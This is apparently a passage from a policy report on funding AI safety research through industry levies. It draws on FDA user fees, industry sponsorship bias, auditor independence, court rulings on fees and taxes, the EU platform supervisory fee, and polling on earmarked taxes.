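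The difficulty of reviewing some drugs doesn't seem to explain why those approved just before the deadline cause more problems, because drugs approved after it, which took even longer to review, did not do badly. But reviewers choose which drugs to hold back. If they delay the ones with visible problems until the company has dealt with them, the drugs approved after the deadline will be unusually safe, and the comparison will exaggerate the danger of approving a drug just in time.

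FDA officials disputed the study's data in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and colleagues replied that the link remained after corrections. In 2012, a larger study by Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. A 2026 review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the link only as potential.

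Faster approval also saves lives. In a 2008 cost-benefit study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years.

Faster review helps patients most when the drug is a good one. *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes one study in which drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. In another, the typical benefit to a patient was 0.175 years of full health (about 64 days) for uses with priority review, compared with less than three days for other uses. The FDA gives priority to drugs that look promising, so the faster review did not cause that difference, but the difference does show why patients would lose more from delays to those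 drugs.

The fees probably did more good than harm, mostly by paying for reviewers. Public money could have paid for the same reviewers without giving companies a say in the deadlines. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. They thought this would keep reviews just as efficient with less risk.

A deadline could do more damage in AI testing than in drug review. When the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market, so drug companies need the agency to be well staffed. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the federal testing centre, should evaluate advanced models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished in time. A developer in a hurry would therefore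 do better if CAISI were understaffed.

### When an interested industry pays for research

Funders can bias research without anyone faking a result. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsors may get more favourable results by choosing what to compare, what to measure and what to publish. For example, a company can test its new drug against too small a dose of a rival's.

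The effect can be much larger when a whole industry is under threat. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking, of which 39 concluded that it was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39.

AI developers could mislead people in the same way with honest studies. Suppose they paid for 20 studies of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests, where their models do well, and none of whether AI agents conceal what they are doing. Every paper might be accurate, yet someone who read all 20 would be too confident in the models' safety.

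Industry money does less damage when the industry does not choose the projects. The Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research organization in Boston founded in 1980, gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines, but neither side picks the studies. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that upheld earlier research linking air pollution to early deaths, although the findings supported regulations that much of industry opposed.

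A levy can prevent the companies that pay it from choosing which projects it funds. Britain's gambling levy does this by sending most of its research money to the national research funder. But AI developers would keep one kind of influence that casinos lack, because researchers often need access to their models. A developer could withdraw that access after an unwelcome paper. The law could require developers to give access on equal terms to everyone with a grant. It could also give developers 30 days to check a paper for security risks, but no right to delay it for any other reason.

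### Four ways to run an AI safety fund

A legislature could give the money to a ministry, an independent research council, or a board that includes the industry. It could also leave the money with developers and make them hire licensed auditors.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Accountability to voters | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry | Weak at first, because of government pay | Fairly good from developers, poor from politicians | Strong | Good if the law requires it |
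| Research council | Good on published research | Good if reviewers have few ties to developers | Indirect | Poor without legal rights |
| Board with industry seats | Very good | Poor | Weak | Good, but on developers' terms |
| Auditors hired by developers | Good | Poor without strong safeguards | Weak, through licensing | Very good, one client at a time |

A ministry is the most directly accountable to voters, who can remove the government if it wastes the money. It can also use secret intelligence and the state's knowledge of weapons. Khan notes that the US government lacks access to models, up-to-date methods and the developers' own experts, all of which it would also need. But because there are only about five leading developers, Khan thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. For research grants, the greater worry is that a minister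 could withhold money from work that embarrassed the government or a favoured national company.

A research council protects grants from ministers by letting other scientists judge them, but in a small field many of those scientists have ties to developers. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified reviewers have recently worked for one or own its shares. The chance that a randomly chosen panel of five has no such member is

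0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

or 8 per cent. Excluding them all would leave the council short of reviewers. It could instead stop people from judging work on their own company's models or those of its rivals, and fill the gaps with specialists in computer security or statistics.

Industry members would help a board avoid outdated or unworkable projects, but voting rules can give them more power than their share of seats. On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, three industry members need two allies to approve a grant. If a grant needs six votes, the same three need only one ally to block it, even though the higher threshold looks like a stricter safeguard. They could offer most of their expertise as non-voting advisers.

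A council seems the best choice to control spending on shared research, provided a government office has the legal power to get the council's researchers access to models. The legislature would set the council's purpose and budget but not choose the projects.

### Developers that hire their own auditors

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* relies on private auditors. It defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each one would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The biggest developers would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. This second check matters more, because a company could comply fully with a framework that is too weak.

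Under the bill, the developer and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. Licensed verifiers would have to disclose their sources of funding and report at least every six months. They would have a right to see unredacted records and speak to staff. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

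However, the developer would still choose its verifier and could switch to another later. Suppose a verifier has five clients, and each brings in $2 million in profit a year for five years, or $10 million in total. If a harsh report makes a client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the verifier $3 million on average. Losing its licence would cost the verifier all five clients, or $50 million. Leniency therefore pays unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 6 percentage points. A catastrophe that would expose a lenient verifier may be much less likely than that in any given year, so regulators would have to catch poor work before anything went wrong.

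Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Their experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), covered 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less.

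Congress could do the same for AI by having the government assign licensed verifiers and pay them from an assessment on developers. The July text includes a small fee on large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. With so few developers and verifiers, random assignment would sometimes produce a poor match, so the government might need to choose from a shortlist of qualified verifiers. Verifiers would keep their access to the models, and a developer could no longer dismiss a verifier for a harsh report.

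### Telling safety work from product work

A fund can be independent of developers and still spend its money on improving their products. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. The method made models more likely to do what people wanted and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The research was worth doing, but companies now have a strong commercial incentive to pay for more of it themselves.

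One test is whether a project makes a model safer by more than its general ability would predict. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests rise along with general capability, so a developer can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. A fund could estimate the usual relationship from existing models and look for gains beyond it. Suppose the relationship is

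expected safety score = 20 + 0.5 × capability score

and a model starts with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 50. One project raises its capability to 64 and its safety to 58. The expected safety score is now 52, so 6 of the 8 points gained go beyond what the extra capability would predict. Another project raises capability to 70 and safety to 55, exactly the expected score. Developers would probably pay for the second project without a grant.

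The test has limits because researchers can learn to raise a score without making anything safer, and much useful work has no score at all, such as a study showing that a popular safeguard fails. The fund could ask applicants whose work has no score to name the harm that concerns them, explain what a developer or regulator might do differently because of the result, and say why no company would pay for the work. "The product would be more reliable" is a poor answer to the first two requests, and it suggests that a company would pay for the work.

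Many projects will serve both safety and commercial purposes, and the fund need not cover their full cost. FDA staff record how they spend their time so that drug fees pay only for permitted work, and the agency splits the cost of contracts that serve several programmes. Similarly, if researchers expect to use a $5 million testing system 60 per cent of the time to look for dangerous behaviour and 40 per cent to compare commercial features, the fund could pay $3 million.

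Applicants will describe their work in whatever way wins grants, so the fund should also check what happened afterwards. Each year it could pick a tenth of the grants that ended two years earlier and pay outsiders to find out who used the results and for what. If the main users were the developers' product teams, the fund could stop paying for that kind of work and leave it to the companies.

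## Securing legal authority and public consent

Companies that dislike a levy can challenge it in court, often over who set the charge and by what procedure. Voters rarely care about such details, but a levy they never accepted is easy for the next government to repeal.

### When an agency can charge without a new law

In the early 1970s the FCC, the federal communications regulator, began charging cable television companies 30 cents a year for each subscriber. It expected to raise about $1.1 million, the whole cost of regulating cable. Subscribers typically paid $60 a year, so the fee took about 0.5% of a company's subscription revenue. The FCC relied on the 1952 statute that lets agencies charge for a service or thing of value.

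In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), a majority of the US Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider the fees it charged cable companies. Justice William Douglas wrote that a fee pays for a benefit "not shared by other members of society". Cable regulation also protected the public, so the FCC could not charge the companies its full cost. The justices left the 1952 statute authorizing the fees in place but read it narrowly, because a broader reading might have given an agency Congress's power to tax.

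In the companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, the US Supreme Court also rejected annual charges on electricity and gas companies in proportion to their sales or deliveries. It reasoned that a fee presupposes an application from whoever pays it.

Suppose a federal agency spends $3 million testing models that developers submit and $20 million on research that anyone can use. It could probably charge the developers for the testing under the 1952 statute. Congress would have to pass a new law to make them pay for the research as well.

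The difference between a tax and a fee matters even more for exports, which the American Constitution forbids Congress to tax. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of cargo, earmarked for maintaining harbours. The justices unanimously held that exporters did not have to pay it. The value of a ship's cargo does not determine how much the ship uses the harbour, so the charge was a tax rather than a fee. An export charge set as a percentage of the price of AI chips would have the same weakness. A charge for the cost of processing an export licence would be much safer.

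### Lead paint and California's two-thirds rule

In California, the legislative vote needed to pass a state levy depends on whether the levy is a tax. Proposition 13, the 1978 measure that limited property taxes, also required two-thirds of each house of the legislature to approve an increase in state taxes. A regulatory fee needed only a simple majority.

In 1991 the legislature voted by simple majority to charge companies whose products had contributed to lead contamination. The money paid for screening and follow-up care for children at risk of lead poisoning. Sinclair Paint, which owed about $98,000, sued for a refund, arguing that the charge was really a tax.

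The California Supreme Court disagreed in 1997, holding that the state could use a regulatory fee to make companies pay for harm their products had done, even though the money helped children rather than the payers. The state had to show the programme's estimated cost and that each company's share was reasonably related to its part in the problem. The court's reasoning matched Pigou's argument and would have suited an AI safety levy well.

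Voters largely closed this route in 2010 by passing Proposition 26 with less than 53 per cent of the vote. It defines any charge the state imposes as a tax unless it falls under a listed exception, and requires the state to prove that the exception applies. The exceptions include charges for a specific benefit or service to the payer, and for the reasonable cost of licences, inspections and audits. California's legislature could therefore still approve a charge for auditing a developer's models by simple majority. A levy for general safety research would almost certainly need two-thirds of each house, which means 54 votes instead of 41 in the Assembly and 27 instead of 21 in the Senate.

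Auctioning permits might be another way to avoid the rule. California sells permits to emit greenhouse gases, and in 2017 a state appeal court held, by two votes to one, that the proceeds were not a tax because companies chose to buy the permits and received something valuable that they could resell. The state could make a similar argument for selling permits to train very large models. But the emissions law dated from 2006, so the judges applied the rules from before Proposition 26.

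### How much a legislature can leave to the agency

Even when Congress clearly authorises a charge, it may not want to set the rate itself. The law behind the Universal Service Fund, for example, lets the FCC set the rate that telephone companies pay, with no maximum.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, challenged the 25.2 per cent rate for early 2022. It argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress cannot let an agency set a tax without a numerical limit. Six justices of the US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). They held that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and that the same test applies to taxes and fees.

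Justice Elena Kagan explained why a numeric cap is a poor test of whether a law limits what an agency can collect. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, but a law with tight limits expressed in words would fail. Many financial regulators also depend on laws that set no figure. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional reserve banks whatever it needs to cover its expenses.

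The universal service law requires the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for its programmes. The majority read this as a maximum as well as a minimum, since someone asked to order sufficient food for five people should not order 500 pizzas. But such a limit means little unless the law also specifies what the money is for. Congress had named the beneficiaries, including poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, and had limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use.

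A law that let an agency collect whatever was "sufficient for AI safety" would give much less guidance, because people can claim that almost any project makes AI safer. Congress could improve the law by listing the harms it is concerned about, the kinds of work the fund may support and who may receive grants. The majority accepted that the definition of universal service could change with technology, so the list would not have to name particular testing methods.

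A dollar cap would still be a sensible precaution. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by two other justices, treated the charge as a tax that needed a firmer limit. Castle points out in *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework* that Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported the majority partly because he considered the FCC an executive agency, not an independent one. An independent AI fund that set its own levy could therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one whose rate was set by the Commerce Department.

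The challengers also objected to the role of the fund's administrator, a private company owned by an association of telephone carriers. The company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. The US Supreme Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and can change its figures. An AI industry board could likewise propose a budget, provided a public official made the final decision.

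### Funding outside the annual budget

A levy does little to protect research if Congress has to release the money every year, as the nuclear waste fund showed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer lending law, has more secure funding. Its director can draw whatever is "reasonably necessary" from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, up to a cap. When lenders challenged the law, the cap was 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $734 million in fiscal 2022.

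Associations of payday lenders argued that this took public money without a proper appropriation. The US Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for stated purposes. It does not have to expire each year. The first Congress let the Post Office and the Customs Service fund themselves from the money they collected, with no time limit.

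By this reasoning, Congress could send the proceeds of an AI levy straight to a safety fund. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* notes that the ruling does not stop Congress from changing the bureau's funding later. Congress soon cut the bureau's maximum funding from $785.4 million in 2024 to $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

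The bureau's own leadership then became the problem. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the acting director, Russell Vought, could not lawfully request money because the Federal Reserve had no "earnings", which the department took to mean profits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* reports that Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the reasoning flawed, noting that the bureau had long requested money even when the Federal Reserve was making a loss. Vought then requested the money. Mondaq's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* reports that a second judge, in California, also ruled against the administration.

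The dispute suggests two precautions for an AI fund. The law should require the money to be transferred automatically, so that a hostile director cannot cut off the fund by declining to request the money. It should also define the source of the money in terms that leave little room for argument, such as "all receipts from the levy".

### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The closest existing model for an assessment on AI developers may be the supervisory fee in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which very large online platforms and search engines pay to fund the European Commission's supervision of them. The Commission first divides next year's estimated costs among the services, allowing for the number of days each has been subject to supervision. It then adjusts each share according to the service's average monthly users in the EU.

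The law also caps each company's total fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and one with a small profit pays little. Under the Commission's method, more profitable companies cover the shortfall.

| Platform | Share by users (€ million) | Worldwide profit (€ billion) | Cap (€ million) | Fee (€ million) |
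| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 50 | 25 | 19 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 25 | 19 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 10 | Loss | 0 | 0 |

Platforms A and B pay 95 per cent of the bill for half of the users. Meta and TikTok both complained about this and sued. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Although that sum is trivial for Meta, a company may still sue over the rule that produced it. A cap based on profit would suit AI developers badly, because several leading ones make no profit.

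Both companies won in September 2025, on a narrower point. To count users consistently, the Commission had applied the same method to every platform, using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It set out this method in an annex to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, but held that the method belonged in a delegated act because the number of users was essential to the fee. A delegated act is a form of EU regulation to which the European Parliament and member governments can object before it takes effect.

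The judges annulled the 2023 fee decisions but left them temporarily in force because refunds could have deprived the Commission of money it needed for supervision, and because the companies still had a duty to pay. The Commission would have up to 12 months from the date the judgments became final to adopt the method properly and issue new bills, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

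A Commission spokesperson called this a "purely formal correction", according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. That may be too optimistic, because the judges did not rule on TikTok's objections to the profit cap or to how the Commission redistributed the remaining costs. Later lawsuits have challenged the Commission's use of group-wide profit figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

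By the end of March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and 11 cases about the fees were pending, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined the litigation. Yet every company had paid its 2025 bill on time, a total of €54.8 million.

The same report shows how easily a regulator can overcharge. The Commission had estimated that supervision would cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the €15.7 million surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027. The fee doesn't cover some work under the Act, such as general policy guidance and monitoring national laws, which the EU funded with €3.6 million from its ordinary budget in 2025.

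New York's RAISE Act likewise leaves the formula for dividing costs to regulators. American state law differs from EU law, but the precaution is easy to take anywhere. The legislature can name the measure used to divide costs, such as revenue, and have the regulator publish the method as a formal rule before sending the first bill.

### When payers object to the message

Some companies object to messages that the government or an industry board funds with a levy. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits the government's power to make people pay for private speech they dislike. The main cases concern farm levies.

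A 1990 law let a council of mushroom producers and importers charge up to one cent a pound, and most of the money paid for advertising. United Foods, a Tennessee grower, refused to pay for advertisements that treated all mushrooms alike because it wanted to persuade shoppers that its own were better. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed with the company. Four years earlier, the Court had upheld a similar charge on California fruit growers. That charge was part of a much wider programme that also regulated how growers sold their fruit, while the mushroom programme did little except advertise.

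Cattle sellers made almost the same complaint in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) and lost. They had to pay $1 per head of cattle to fund beef promotion, including advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The majority held that the advertisements were the government's own speech, because Congress had set the overall message and the Secretary of Agriculture had final control over the wording, and that taxpayers have no constitutional right to withhold money from government speech they dislike.

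An AI levy that paid for laboratory research would be less vulnerable to legal challenge than one that paid for advertising. But if an independent council used developers' money for a campaign warning the public about their products, the developers could cite *United Foods* against it. Closer government control would strengthen the legal defence but weaken the council's independence. It would be simpler to let the council fund research and leave public campaigns to a government department.

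### Do earmarks make taxes more popular?

The best evidence on whether earmarks win support comes from carbon taxes, which, like a compute levy, charge companies for something that may harm everyone. *Public Views on a Carbon Tax Depend on the Proposed Use of Revenue* (David Amdur, Barry Rabe and Christopher Borick, 2014) reports a survey of about 800 Americans.

| Use of the carbon tax revenue | Support |
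| --- | --- |
| Not stated | 34% |
| Reducing the federal deficit | 38% |
| Rebates to the public | 56% |
| Research on renewable energy | 60% |

Naming renewable energy research as the purpose raised support by 26 percentage points, while naming deficit reduction, which is close to what the general fund offers, raised it by only four. In a Norwegian experiment where people chose between different fuel taxes, Håkon Sælen and Steffen Kallbekken found in 2011 that a majority would accept an increase of up to 15 per cent if the revenue went to environmental measures.

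One explanation is that many people doubt a higher price will change anyone's behaviour, so they want the revenue spent on addressing the problem instead. A low levy on AI would indeed change behaviour little.

Real votes give less reason for optimism. In 2016 voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money through cuts in other taxes, with about 41 per cent in favour. In 2018 they rejected a carbon fee earmarked mainly for environmental projects, with about 43 per cent in favour. The earmarked version did slightly better, but by far less than 26 points. However, the two proposals also differed in other ways, and oil companies spent heavily against the second.

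*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, a study of both votes by Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor, estimates that the campaigns reduced support to 20 points below what surveys would have predicted. Conservative areas preferred the tax cuts and liberal areas preferred the environmental spending, so the earmark gained some supporters and lost others. AI developers could afford a campaign at least as large as the oil companies'.

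People may also fail to notice where the money goes. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of a carbon tax whose revenue mostly went back to households. They also surveyed Swiss residents, who receive a similar rebate. Many people in both countries did not know about the rebates or underestimated their size.

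When Mildenberger and colleagues told people the true amount of their rebates, support rose modestly in Switzerland. In Canada it did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty shaped people's opinions of the rebates more than the amounts did. Canada stopped charging consumers the tax in April 2025, although government figures showed that most households got back more than they paid directly.

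These rebates do not fund research, so the study does not directly test an earmark for AI safety. But research grants are harder to see than a rebate in a household's bank account, so the public may know even less about them.

### Britain's Health and Social Care Levy

Health care is among the most popular purposes for a tax, yet Britain's levy for it lasted only seven months. In September 2021 Boris Johnson's government announced a Health and Social Care Levy to help the National Health Service recover from the pandemic and to pay for social care, such as help for frail older people. The government expected the levy to raise about £12 billion a year.

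The levy began in April 2022 as a temporary increase of 1.25 percentage points in National Insurance for employees, employers and the self-employed. The government put the cost to someone earning £30,000 at about £255 a year, in addition to what the employer paid. From April 2023 it would have become a separate charge under its own name, which working pensioners would also have paid.

That never happened. In September 2022 a new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced that the increase would end on 6 November, and Parliament repealed the levy the following month. The Conservatives, who had introduced the levy, were still in power. Liz Truss had promised to reverse it during her campaign to replace Johnson, and Kwarteng presented the repeal as a way to help workers and businesses.

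Kwarteng also promised that health and social care would get as much money as they would have with the levy. This made repeal much easier, because nobody had to say which hospitals would lose money. It also showed how weak the earmark was. If the government could keep spending unchanged without the levy, taxpayers had reason to wonder how far their payments had ever determined the health service's funding.

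### What the polls on taxing AI ask

Polls published in 2026 suggest that Americans favour taxing AI companies. Ramzanali cites two, both from groups with political aims. Project 270 reported in October that 64 per cent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In June, Working Families Power, a progressive organisation, reported that 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers.

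Neither result is about a tax that would fund safety. The first groups AI companies with big technology companies, which people may want to tax for many other reasons. The second names a purpose but also describes the companies as replacing workers, so it is unclear whether the earmark or the description persuaded people. Fewer of these voters might support a 1 per cent levy on training runs than a tax on layoffs.

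A pollster could test whether naming safety research as the purpose of an AI levy changes support for it by splitting a sample randomly in half, describing the same tax to everyone, and mentioning the purpose to only one half. With 1,000 people in total, a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. A gap as large as the one in the American carbon tax survey would be obvious, but detecting a more realistic gap of three points would take more than 4,000 people.

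The name of a charge can also affect public support for it. In an experiment published in 2010 by David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, 898 Americans chose between otherwise identical products, such as airline tickets, one of which cost more because it included a charge for carbon emissions. The money went to the same purpose whether the charge was called a "tax" or an "offset", but Republicans and independents were more willing to pay it when it was called an offset. The name had little effect on Democrats. A poll about an "AI safety contribution" would probably find more support than one about an "AI tax", even if the two laws were identical.

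### Support won by a misleading label

Public support helps a levy pass, but it gives people good reason to accept the levy only if its supporters understood what they were backing. Suppose 60 per cent of voters back a $100 million levy because they think it will add $100 million to safety research. If it adds only $50 million, as in the earlier example, those voters would have been misled even though the levy's label was accurate.

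The pollster could measure how much this matters by also telling a third group that the legislature could cut its existing safety budget once the levy begins. If support fell from 60 to 45 per cent, a quarter of the levy's support would have depended on the assumption that the existing budget would be kept, which the law did not guarantee. That result would give the sponsor good reason to add a minimum for existing safety spending to the bill.

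A levy can also be legitimate without being popular. Few people would campaign for the assessments that American banks pay their supervisors, but Congress authorised them, the supervisors publish the rates, and banks can go to court if a charge exceeds the law. Developers need not like an AI levy, but they can fairly ask for a rule they can check and a way to challenge mistakes.

The most useful information for the public is how much the government already spends on AI safety. If the bill, or the ballot paper in a referendum, listed that amount beside the levy's expected revenue, voters could judge the proposal before accepting it. A few years later, they could also check whether the government had cut its existing spending.
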